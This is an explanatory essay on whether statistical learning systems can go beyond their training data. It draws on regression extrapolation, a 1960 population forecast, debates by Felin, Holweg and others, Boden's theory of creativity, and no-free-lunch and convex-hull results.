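# Can Machine Learning Solve Problems Unlike Those It Was Trained On?

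## Linear regression, extrapolation and what the claim says

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from sorted mail, a weather model from decades of past weather, and a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) from a very large body of text. All of them are statistical, meaning that training adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs match the examples well. Many writers argue from this that a system that has only learned patterns in past data can only project those patterns, so it must fail in a situation without precedent and cannot create anything new.

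People who make this argument usually picture a line drawn through points on a graph and extended past the last point. Working through this simplest case is enough to show where the error comes from.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Linear regression fits a straight line, y = a + bx, to a set of points. The standard way to choose a and b is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The slope b equals Sxy/Sxx, where Sxy is the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ), Sxx is the sum of (x − x̄)², and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the x and y values. The line must pass through the average point (x̄, ȳ), so a = ȳ − bx̄.

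Suppose the true rule is y = x², and someone who does not know this fits a straight line to five observations. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the y values are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The least-squares line is y = 6x − 7. It fits these points well, with an R² (the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for) of about 0.96 and no error larger than 2. But at x = 10 the line gives 53, while the true value is 100.

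Statisticians know that predictions become less certain away from the data, and they have a formula for it. The standard error of a prediction at x is

s·√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

where n is the number of points and s is the typical size of the gaps between the points and the line (here √(14/3), about 2.16). Under the root, the 1 stands for the scatter of a single new observation, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term depends on x, and it grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. With five points, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to either side.

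| x | True value | Line | 95% interval | Does it contain the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 3.5 to 18.5 | yes |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | 14.3 to 31.7 | yes |
| 6 | 36 | 29 | 19.0 to 39.0 | yes |
| 7 | 49 | 35 | 23.5 to 46.5 | no |
| 10 | 100 | 53 | 36.0 to 70.0 | no |

The interval is more than twice as wide at x = 10 as at x = 3, but it still misses the true value by 30. It already fails at x = 7, two steps past the last observation. The formula assumes that the truth is a straight line with random scatter around it, so the interval measures only how far five scattered points might mislead an analyst about which straight line is correct. It makes no allowance for a curve. The gaps between the data and the fitted line are +2, −1, −2, −1 and +2, a U shape that an experienced analyst would notice as a hint of a curve. In noisier data, the hint would probably vanish.

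### What settles the answer where there are no data

Adding x² as an input lets the same method fit y = a + bx + cx². Least squares then gives a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the prediction at x = 10 is 100. Statisticians still count this as linear regression, because the formula is linear in a, b and c. The five data points and the fitting procedure are unchanged, but the extrapolation is now exact at any distance. The earlier extrapolation failed because the formula could only fit straight lines, not because the method was statistical.

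The five points alone do not establish that the underlying curve is the parabola. The curve y = x² + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) also passes through all of them, whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at each one. With c = 0.01 it gives about 251 at x = 10, and with c = −0.01 about −51. All of these curves fit the five points equally well, so choosing between them requires a further assumption, in this case a preference for low powers of x. Researchers call such assumptions a method's inductive bias. They determine how the method generalises where the data leave the matter open.

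Jesse Dunietz, in Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016), uses a puzzle that went round an office by email to show that different rules can fit the same examples but give different answers to a new one. In the puzzle, 1 and 4 give 5, 2 and 5 give 12, and 3 and 6 give 21. The task is to find what 8 and 11 give. Multiplying the first number by one more than the second fits all three examples and gives 96. Adding both numbers to the previous answer also fits, but gives 40. Dunietz offers a third, deliberately ugly rule that fits too: add 3 to the previous answer, divide by 5, add the product of the two numbers, and round. This gives 93. People settle on one answer because they find some patterns more natural than others, and a learning program also needs some way to favour certain patterns.

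The training distribution is the range and mix of examples a model learned from, here five values of x between 1 and 5. A case from a different source or range is out-of-distribution. Interpolation is prediction inside the region that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. With one variable, the region is an interval. With images or text, which take thousands of numbers to describe, people disagree about how to define the region. Theorems about extrapolation depend heavily on which definition is used, such as the convex hull (the smallest region without dents that contains every example).

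### The forecast of an infinite population

A well-known forecast of world population went wrong in a second way. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used least squares to fit a curve to 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Most people who studied animal populations held that growth per head slows as a population becomes denser, because its members compete. The three argued that because humans communicate and form coalitions, their growth per head might instead rise with population. Their equation was dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are estimated from the data.

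Exponential growth, however fast, is finite on every date. The solution of this equation is not. The fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the calendar year, and as t approaches 2026.87 the denominator goes to zero and N to infinity. The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was about 7 percent. The decimal corresponds to 13 November 2026, which gave the paper its subtitle. It was also von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The stated margin of error was five and a half years.

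Von Foerster and colleagues presented the extrapolation as short. They wrote that Charlemagne, with the evidence of the time, could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, while a forecaster in 1960 had to go "only 4 percent beyond" the last observation. That figure depends on counting years from the start of the calendar, so that the extrapolation adds 69 years to 1,958. Measured in people, the extrapolation runs from the 2.7 billion that the formula gives for 1958 to infinity. The paper's graph shows years remaining on a logarithmic scale, on which the data fall along a straight line and doomsday is infinitely far away.

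They may not have meant the date entirely seriously. The paper's summary line makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and its closing pages discuss how to hold the birth rate down. They also ran the curve backwards for fun and arrived at a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reads the date as tongue-in-cheek, and that seems right.

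The formula gives roughly 480 billion people for 1 July 2026, while the United Nations projects 8.30 billion for that date, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024.

The case is instructive because the curve worked for so long. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it came closer to the actual population in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the population fell behind it only from about 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) still rates it the best description of the first 290 years of the industrial era. Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted it with data up to 2023, using a transformation that reduces the problem to linear regression. If N is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), then 1/N is a straight line in t, and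 doomsday is where that line crosses zero. From about 1800 to 2000, the actual values of 1/N lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it.

Extrapolating from earlier periods gives the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Yakovenko finds that the world would have 0.2 billion people today if the growth pattern of 10,000 to 3000 BCE had continued, and 0.8 billion if the pattern up to 1700 had continued. Each curve fits its own period well. Yakovenko attributes the break around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels.

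The parabola and population forecasts failed for different reasons. The rule y = x² never changed, and the analyst had chosen the wrong shape, so a better choice of curve would fix the problem. World population did follow something near a hyperbola for a long time, but then the process behind the numbers changed. The United Nations puts fertility at 2.25 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990. To anticipate such a change, a forecaster needs information that a list of population totals does not contain, such as what leads people to have fewer children.

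The forecast still depends heavily on the choice of form. Yakovenko rounds off the hyperbola and gets a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations, whose demographers study fertility, mortality and migration separately, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its projection for 2026 is already above Yakovenko's peak, though part of the gap may come from Yakovenko's use of World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

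### What a neural network shares with regression, and what it does not

Most current machine learning uses neural networks. A network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and applies a fixed non-linear function. The weights are the network's parameters, like a and b in the line. No formula gives the best weights directly, so training proceeds in repeated steps. Each step runs some examples through the network, measures the error, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A line has two parameters and a large language model has many billions, but in both cases training fits parameters to reduce error on examples, and in that sense neural networks do curve fitting.

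In the worked example, the result depended on whether a person thought to supply x² as an input, but a neural network computes intermediate quantities of its own, called learned features. Dunietz's article in Nautilus explains that a network given only the pixels of a photograph learns to detect edges, curves and textures without being told to. Engineers still decide how many layers there are and how the units connect, and those decisions steer the network towards some patterns and away from others. The inductive bias therefore moves from the choice of inputs to the design of the network. A feature that works on the training data is also not guaranteed to work elsewhere.

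A second difference is the task. A language model's examples are passages of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The error at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a much larger error than a hesitant one. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

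Predicting text is, in one sense, pure projection of past patterns, but the text includes sums, computer programs, chess games and proofs, which a model must also predict well to achieve low error. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far more than people have added up in writing. A model whose weights carry out addition will do well on all of these sums, including those on which a model that had only memorised some of them would do badly. Training to predict text therefore favours the general procedure wherever the network can find it. Only experiments can settle whether networks do find such procedures or instead learn shortcuts that hold only near their examples, and the answer may differ between tasks.

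With text, it is also hard to say what lies outside the data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but hardly any of the sensible ones can have occurred in training either. Nearly every paragraph a user types is therefore a new sequence to the model, so literal absence from the training data is a very weak test of novelty.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, differs most from regression. In a common version for language models, the model writes several attempts at solving a problem. An automatic check, called a verifier, marks each attempt as right or wrong. The verifier may be a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. Training then changes the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with new attempts. In other versions, the reward is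 the result of a game or a score from a second model that imitates human judgements.

Linear regression fits a fixed set of data, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data, which change as it improves. The claim that a model "has only learned from what people wrote" fairly describes a base model, but not one that has also learned from the outcomes of millions of its own attempts, many of which no person ever wrote. How much this adds is disputed, partly because the attempts start from what the base model already tends to produce, and partly because someone has to supply a reward that tracks success.

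### Three strengths of the claim

"Machine learning cannot deal with anything new" could mean several things, depending on how new the thing has to be.

In its strongest form, the claim is that a learned system fails even when a known quantity merely falls outside its past range, as with y at x = 10, the population in 2026, or a day hotter than any on record. This is not always true, since the regression with x² among its inputs gets every value right, though a defender can fairly reply that a person supplied the square. The claim still holds up well as a warning, because the line with an R² of 0.96 and the population curve with its 7 percent deviation both show that accuracy inside the range is poor evidence of accuracy beyond it.

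A more moderate version of the claim grants that a learned system may extrapolate a quantity beyond its training range, but denies that it can handle new combinations of known parts. Such a combination could be a program that joins two routines nobody has joined before, or a proof that applies a tool from one field to a problem in another. On this view, the system does well only on arrangements that closely resemble those in its training data.

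The most cautious version of the claim allows for both of these and rules out only new concepts, meaning ideas that nobody could express in the old terms. It is also the hardest version to test, because somebody has to judge whether an idea could not have been expressed before or just hadn't been.

These degrees overlap with a classification by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines a creative idea as one that is both novel and valuable, and describes three ways of arriving at one. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, or "conceptual space", and finds new ideas that its rules allow. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible.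 Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Kekulé allowed the string to close, and this opened up aromatic chemistry.

New concepts correspond closely to Boden's transformational creativity. New combinations include her combinational creativity and much of her exploratory creativity. For example, a grammatical sentence that nobody has uttered is both a new arrangement of known words and an unexplored point in the space of English sentences. New values have no real counterpart because Boden was classifying ideas, not measurements. The closest match is a simple form of exploration, going further along an existing dimension.

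The border between exploring a space and transforming it is not sharp. Any change of rule, however small, permits something the old rules forbade, so whether to call it a tweak or a transformation is partly a matter of judgement. Boden adds in an earlier paper, *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, that this judgement is easier when the space is better defined, which is a reason to give weight to evidence from games and mathematics, where the rules are explicit. Boden also estimates that most of what celebrated artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time in spaces that a rare transformation had opened. So a machine that could never transform a space might still do a large part of the work of science.

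Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. For a trained model, the first kind corresponds to an answer absent from its training data, and the second to an answer nobody had found before. Checking for the first requires searching the training data, which outsiders often cannot do, while checking for the second requires searching the literature. A model that independently derives a theorem from 1850 that was absent from its training data has shown a capacity for novelty, even though mathematicians already knew the theorem.

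The degrees also aren't ordered by difficulty. People find combination the easiest kind of creativity, but in 2009 Boden thought it the hardest for computers. A program could easily join stored concepts forever, but to produce mostly good combinations it needed the enormous store of associations that lets a reader see why Macbeth speaks of sleep as mending a ravelled sleeve. No program of the time had anything like it. Language models, trained later on a large share of the world's writing, have much of that store, but they may still be unreliable about a number slightly larger than any they have seen.

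## The argument that learning from past data cannot produce new knowledge

Doubts about machine originality predate machine learning. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Lovelace was describing a machine whose every step a person specifies. Nobody writes the rules inside a trained model, so people who raise the objection today trace the model's output to its training data instead of to a programmer's orders.

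A century earlier, David Hume had asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic does not justify it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience does not either, because arguing that the past will remain a good guide since it has been one so far assumes what needs to be shown. This is the problem of induction, and the no-free-lunch theorems are related mathematical results. The problem applies equally to a person who expects bread to nourish tomorrow and to a regression line fitted to past data. Concluding that machines are worse off than people therefore requires a further claim about something people have and machines lack.

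### Looking backward and looking forward

The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, supply such a claim. They write mostly about language models but extend the argument to any system that predicts from past data. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A trained system's output depends on its training data, which record what people have already observed and written.
2. The system has no test of truth except how often a claim occurs in those data, so its assertions follow the weight of existing text.
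3. New knowledge often begins with a belief that the existing evidence does not support. The person who holds it works out a causal theory of how it could be true, and uses the theory to choose experiments that produce new evidence.
4. A system that matches its beliefs to past data cannot form such a belief, and it has no causal theory from which to derive experiments.

They conclude that a language model cannot generate new knowledge, apart from "random flukes". They call a belief that is stronger than the evidence supports a data-belief asymmetry. The usual standard of rationality is symmetry, where a belief should be exactly as strong as the evidence for it. This standard is built into Bayesian statistics, which revises probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in.

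Felin and Holweg grant that language models write sentences nobody has written before and can generalise to some extent by analogy. But they argue that the new combinations are only in the wording, and that models cannot produce new concepts or new claims about the world. They call a language model "translation generalized", meaning that it turns one way of saying something into another.

To illustrate this, they imagine a language model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, on everything published up to then. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They argue that the model would therefore dismiss Galileo's view as delusional and be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe.

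### Powered flight before 1903

Their longest example is the aeroplane. People had tried and failed for centuries to fly under power. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that they would always fail, because no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds, the heaviest fliers rise with difficulty, and ostriches do not fly at all. The physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had no faith in powered flight. Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, died in a crash in 1896. In 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* estimated that powered flight would take one to ten million years. Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who weighed this evidence properly and trusted the experts would have judged human flight impossible.

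Wilbur Wright wrote of being "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville looked for the reason behind each earlier failure instead of counting the failures, and they decided that building a flying machine meant solving the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. This analysis determined what they measured and gave them a reason to collect the data needed for an aeroplane, which nobody yet had. They watched how birds position their wings when they bank into a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at the weight of birds. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel and systematically varied the shape and angle of the wing. Their figures differed from those of Lilienthal, who had tested only one shape.

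The example is good evidence for the value of a theory, but weaker evidence for the value of believing against the data, because the data did not all point against flight. Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides in heavier-than-air craft before the fatal one. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate among strategy scholars, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School points out that the Wrights built on 30 years of aviation research. Felin and Holweg themselves describe the brothers writing to the Smithsonian for records of earlier attempts. A careful reader of those records had reasons for hope that a count of failures leaves out.

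People can also run an experiment without believing that it will work. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's readiness to act on it, but that readiness also depends on the stakes. If a trial costs c, success is worth V and the probability of success is p, the trial has a positive expected return whenever pV > c. When V is a thousand times c, a probability of 1 in 500 is enough. A strictly Bayesian inventor could therefore have built the wind tunnel even while thinking powered flight very improbable.

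Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case that turned out well, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time. Contrarian belief motivates people to experiment, but only the experiments distinguish the Wrights from the many inventors who were equally convinced and wrong.

### Causes and hypotheses

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes more exactly what past data lack. *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie, arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. The introductory essay to the journal issue that carried the strategy debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), repeats Pearl's example of shoppers who buy toothpaste and also tend to buy floss.

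Some invented numbers show how the rungs differ. Suppose 400 of 1,000 shoppers buy toothpaste and half of those also buy floss, while only 60 of the other 600 do. The association is that 50 percent of toothpaste buyers buy floss, compared with 10 percent of other shoppers. An intervention would be to put free toothpaste in every basket. If having toothpaste reminds people to buy floss, the share who buy floss rises to 50 percent. If instead some people buy both because they care about their teeth, the share stays at 26 percent, the average over all shoppers. The sales records are the same in both cases, so no number of records can show which is true, but a trial in the shop would. The counterfactual question is whether a particular shopper who bought both would have bought floss without the toothpaste. A trial gives only rates for groups, so answering this question also requires a model of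 what leads shoppers to buy things.

This is a real limit, and it applies to any person or machine that has only passive records. Much of Pearl's work is about giving machines causal models so that they can move beyond the lowest rung. With a correct diagram of which variables affect which, a program can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention from passive records. A language model's data also include more than passive records. They contain reports of trials and explanations of mechanisms, so a model can learn that smoking causes cancer from people who established it by other means. The ladder rules out only discovering a new causal relation from associations alone, with no causal assumptions and no trial.

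Erik Larson, a computer scientist, thinks the gap lies in forming hypotheses. His book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between induction and abduction. Induction generalises from cases, as when someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Abduction starts from a puzzling fact and guesses at an explanation, as a doctor does with an odd set of symptoms. Larson argues that machine learning is automated induction, that more induction never turns into abduction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction. *Theory-Based Decisions* (2024), an essay on the school of strategy research to which Felin belongs, makes the related complaint that Bayesian methods cannot deal with unknown events. Bayes' rule shifts probability among the hypotheses already listed, without adding new ones.

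Larson is right about the regressions in the previous section, since a program that fits a and b will never propose a new variable. The case is less clear for language models. Their training text is full of diagnoses, detective stories and scientific papers, and predicting how such a text continues often means producing the explanation. Rosco Hunter's blog post *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holwig* (2024) compares this ability to grammar, which nobody programmed either: early models wrote ungrammatical babble, and larger ones picked up the rules without instruction. Hunter predicts that logic will follow the same course, but grammar is a favourable case because nearly every sentence in the data illustrates it.

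### Does past text limit a model to past conclusions?

An output can depend entirely on past data without being contained in them. The regression with x² among its inputs gave 100 at x = 10, a value that appeared in none of the five observations. Similarly, a theorem may be new even though its proof depends on axioms that everyone already accepts.

Published findings can also have implications that no one has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. He had formed the hypothesis entirely from past text, by combining known findings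 in a new way.

The claim that a model must side with the majority of its sources also misdescribes training. A base model that inserted the majority opinion halfway through a treatise by Copernicus would predict the next words badly, so training pushes it to represent minority views as well. Brette (2025) observes on his blog that a model trained on texts that describe the Earth as round and others that describe it as flat will answer differently depending on how the user cues it. He criticizes such a model for having no consistent body of knowledge, and adds that choosing better texts would not help, because science does not grow simply by piling up observations. But because the model can argue either side, it is not confined to the view that appears more often in its sources.

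Hunter asked Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, whether a table is conscious, and it answered no. When told to answer as a creative scientist who looks for theories behind unexpected phenomena, it speculated that consciousness might arise from the particles in the table. This refutes the claim that models can only state orthodox views, but a model that will defend any position on request still needs a way to find out which positions are worth defending.

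The thought experiment about 1633 tests that kind of judgement more than originality. Copernicus had published in 1543, Kepler had described elliptical orbits in 1609, and Galileo's own *Dialogue* came out in 1632, so the heliocentric theory would already have been in the training data. A test of originality would have to ask for something nobody had yet written, such as Newton's law of gravitation. In an essay in the 2026 debate, Felin cites models trained only on old text as a real version of the experiment and states that they cannot reason about new problems, but gives no test results.

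### Systems that act and check

Galileo had a telescope as well as texts. Felin and Holweg say that a language model has no access to truth "through experimentation", which is correct for a model that only reads and writes. Hunter concedes that a system that cannot act on its environment cannot learn new facts about it, but argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words, so a model could learn to produce one. When a model sends its output to a laboratory robot, a compiler or a proof checker and gets the result back, it receives information that was not in its training data, so the premise that its inputs are all past human writing no longer holds.

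The same point weakens another piece of their evidence, research in which models deteriorated and eventually collapsed when trained on their own output. That happens when the output is not checked before it is used for training. A verifier that discards wrong attempts adds information in every round.

Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, bases his reply in the debate on this. He writes that chess and Go programs combine a rough judgement of each position with a search through an enormous number of moves. In a proposal printed by Chatterji and colleagues, he suggests that business strategy could work the same way if researchers found reliable ways to score a strategy. His evidence so far is modest. Experienced investors rated business plans from a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator, but those ratings don't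 show that the plans would lead to successful companies.

Felin later put more weight on choosing the problem. *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (Felin and Sako, 2025) presents "counter-to-data" reasoning as the key human ability and uses Airbnb as its example. Airbnb's founders ignored experts who saw no market for staying in strangers' homes, and asked what would make strangers trust each other. In the 2026 debate, Felin argues that a theory of invention has to explain why anyone tries a particular new combination of components, because the number of possible combinations is astronomical and nearly all are useless. In his view, people choose one by formulating a problem, which makes a few components relevant, while a model can only follow the associations in its data.

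This objection is stronger than the one about frequency, because blind search is hopeless in most fields, but it does not show that learned associations guide a search badly. A machine could most easily have taken over the Wrights' wind tunnel work, where the task was to vary a shape and measure the lift. It was harder to decide that lift, propulsion and steering were the problems to solve, but even there the brothers had read George Cayley, who had separated lift from propulsion a century earlier.

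Felin cites one study of practice, Bonelli (2025), which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in companies resembling past successes, and less often in the unusual ones that became rare major successes. This is a real drawback of ranking new companies by their likeness to old ones, but the study concerns tools that score candidates, not systems that propose and test ideas. Felin also cites a finding that disagreement among judges is the best predictor of a start-up's success, as evidence that averages miss what matters. But the link between disagreement and success is a statistical pattern in past data, and a program could use it.

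### Would the argument rule out human novelty too?

Csaszar also objects that people learn only from past experience too. If dependence on the past ruled out new knowledge, people could never have produced any. In 1950, Alan Turing made a similar reply to Lovelace, asking who could be certain that their original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

Felin and Holweg answer that people produce far more than their inputs can account for. By their estimate, a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while the language models of early 2024 trained on some 13 trillion tokens, over 350,000 times as many. They attribute the difference to an evolved capacity to form theories, and quote Peirce's view that the human mind is naturally adapted to imagine correct ones.

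The comparison shows that people learn language from much less text. But a built-in tendency to prefer certain theories is an inductive bias, and evolution produced it by trial and selection in past environments. If that process could produce a mind that forms new theories, then being shaped by the past does not by itself prevent a system from forming them. People still disagree about whether training can produce a similar ability, and they cannot settle that by defining "backward-looking."

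### What an argument from principle can settle

Reasoning alone does show that a system can only guess between two hypotheses that fit its data equally well, as with the many curves through the same five points, unless it can gather more data or rely on a correct assumption. The Wrights could not have calculated the lift of an untested wing, however much computing they had, if existing measurements and known physics did not determine it. People have the same limit, and they build wind tunnels to get the measurements they lack.

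The rest of the argument depends on facts about particular systems. Felin and Holweg seem to accept this, since they write that future systems might replicate the reasoning they describe and that machines cannot mimic it "at least presently". By 2026 Felin was writing that AI is backward-looking "by construction", a much stronger claim that would have to hold for systems that experiment and check their own work. Claims about the present also go out of date. Felin and Sako relied partly on ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, on which people still beat every model in December 2024. Models have since improved greatly on such puzzles.

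It is also unclear whether a system must reason as people do to get the same results. *Can AI Do Strategy?* adds a fourth rung to Pearl's ladder of causation, the ability to build a causal model of a situation that does not yet exist. It leaves open whether machines will need this ability or will perform well by other means. The argument from past data is strongest where the answer depends on a measurement that nobody has made, and weakest in pure mathematics. A proof needs no new observations, a computer can check each step, and AI has now solved well-known open problems in the field.

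## What mathematics proves about prediction outside the training data

The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical counterpart to Hume's problem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that all learning methods have the same average error on cases missing from their training data if every possible rule linking inputs to outputs has equal weight. People often take this to mean that no general-purpose learner can exist.

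### No free lunch

A small example shows how the proof works. A learner has seen the labels of three out of five inputs, and each label is either yes or no. The other two can be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. A learner that predicts yes for both gets two right in the first case, one in each of the next two, and none in the last, so it averages one out of two across the four cases. Any other pair of predictions earns the same four scores in a different order. The three known labels do not help, because all four completions are compatible with them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show more generally that with k possible labels, every algorithm gets (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases wrong on average, the same as random guessing.

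Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and seeing which method predicts it best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines one scientist who always picks the method that does best on this test and another who always picks the worst. The theorems imply that the two do equally well, averaged over all possible rules.

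Methods tie on average when each prediction is scored as either right or wrong. Wolpert found that some methods do better than others on average when scored by squared error, as in regression. For example, if every whole number from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be the answer, always guessing 50 gives a mean squared error of 850, while always guessing 0 gives 3,350. But this advantage comes from guessing the middle of the range, and the training data contribute nothing to it.

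The no-free-lunch theorem makes inductive bias necessary, because a method can beat guessing on some rules only by doing worse than guessing on others. It does not show that learning fails in our world, where some rules are far more common than others. Wolpert gave every possible rule equal weight as a mathematical tool, and he warns against reading this as a description of reality. A method's expected performance is its average score over all possible rules, weighted by the probability of each rule, so a method works if it scores well on the rules that actually occur.

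*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes what data would look like if all rules were equally likely. The labels would be random. The paper measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. There are few short programs, so random data almost never have one. The chance that a program could shorten a random string by 100 bits or more is below one in 10²⁹. But Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of real tables and image collections far below the size that random labels would need.

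They also found that networks favour simple patterns even in fields far from the one they were designed for. Image-recognition networks generalised on tables of flight delays and advertisement clicks. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

Wolpert argues that simplicity does not refute the theorems, because a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which rules occur. The two positions are compatible, since some assumption is necessary and Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that a very broad one suits much of the data people care about. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) add in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that many standard methods are best understood as taking two inputs, the data and a model such as "the curve is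 a parabola". Theory can then guarantee that a method does well relative to the model, but nothing guarantees that the model is right, and even a simple one can be wrong, as the hyperbola for world population was.

These results don't show that machines are especially weak at novel problems. In the regression example, x = 2.5 is as unseen as x = 10, so under a uniform average, interpolation is as hopeless as extrapolation. The theorem also applies to people, because, as Wolpert points out, a scientist who turns data into predictions by a fixed procedure counts as a learning algorithm.

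### How many examples surround a new one

A theorem about extrapolation in particular needs a definition of the region that the data cover. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the convex hull. A new point x lies in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them,

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. In a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

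When the data has few dimensions, relatively few examples are needed to surround a new one. Laura Ruis, in a blog post that reproduces part of the work, draws points from a bell-shaped distribution. In two dimensions, 10 examples give a new point a roughly even chance of landing inside the hull. In seven dimensions, the same chance requires about 250.

Balestriero and colleagues give a formula for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training examples goes to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d examples, and to 0 if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives a threshold of 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion examples.

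The true number is far larger, because the cited 1988 theorem is about how many points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the others. Among trillions of points, a few happen to lie unusually near the centre, where they are easier to surround. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that surrounding a typical new point takes roughly d^(d/2) points, which is 10¹⁰⁰ in 100 dimensions.

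The reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half the volume of a ball of radius 1 is more than 0.993 from the centre. Take a new point at that distance and make a flat cut through it, at right angles to the line from the centre. The cap beyond the cut contains about one part in 10⁹⁵ of the ball's volume. If no training example lies in the cap, all of them are on the other side of the cut and the new point is outside their hull. (The formula gives 10¹⁰⁰ instead of 10⁹⁵ because it keeps only the leading term.)

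The number depends on the shape of the data. Bonnet and colleagues also study a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the threshold for a cube.

| Distribution of the points | Approximate threshold | Examples needed when d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | e^(d/2) | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Even, in a cube | 2.14^d | 10³³ |
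| Even, in a ball | d^(d/2) | 10¹⁰⁰ |

These results hold in the limit of many dimensions, so the last column gives rough orders of magnitude. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion, since no data set comes close to even the smallest of these numbers.

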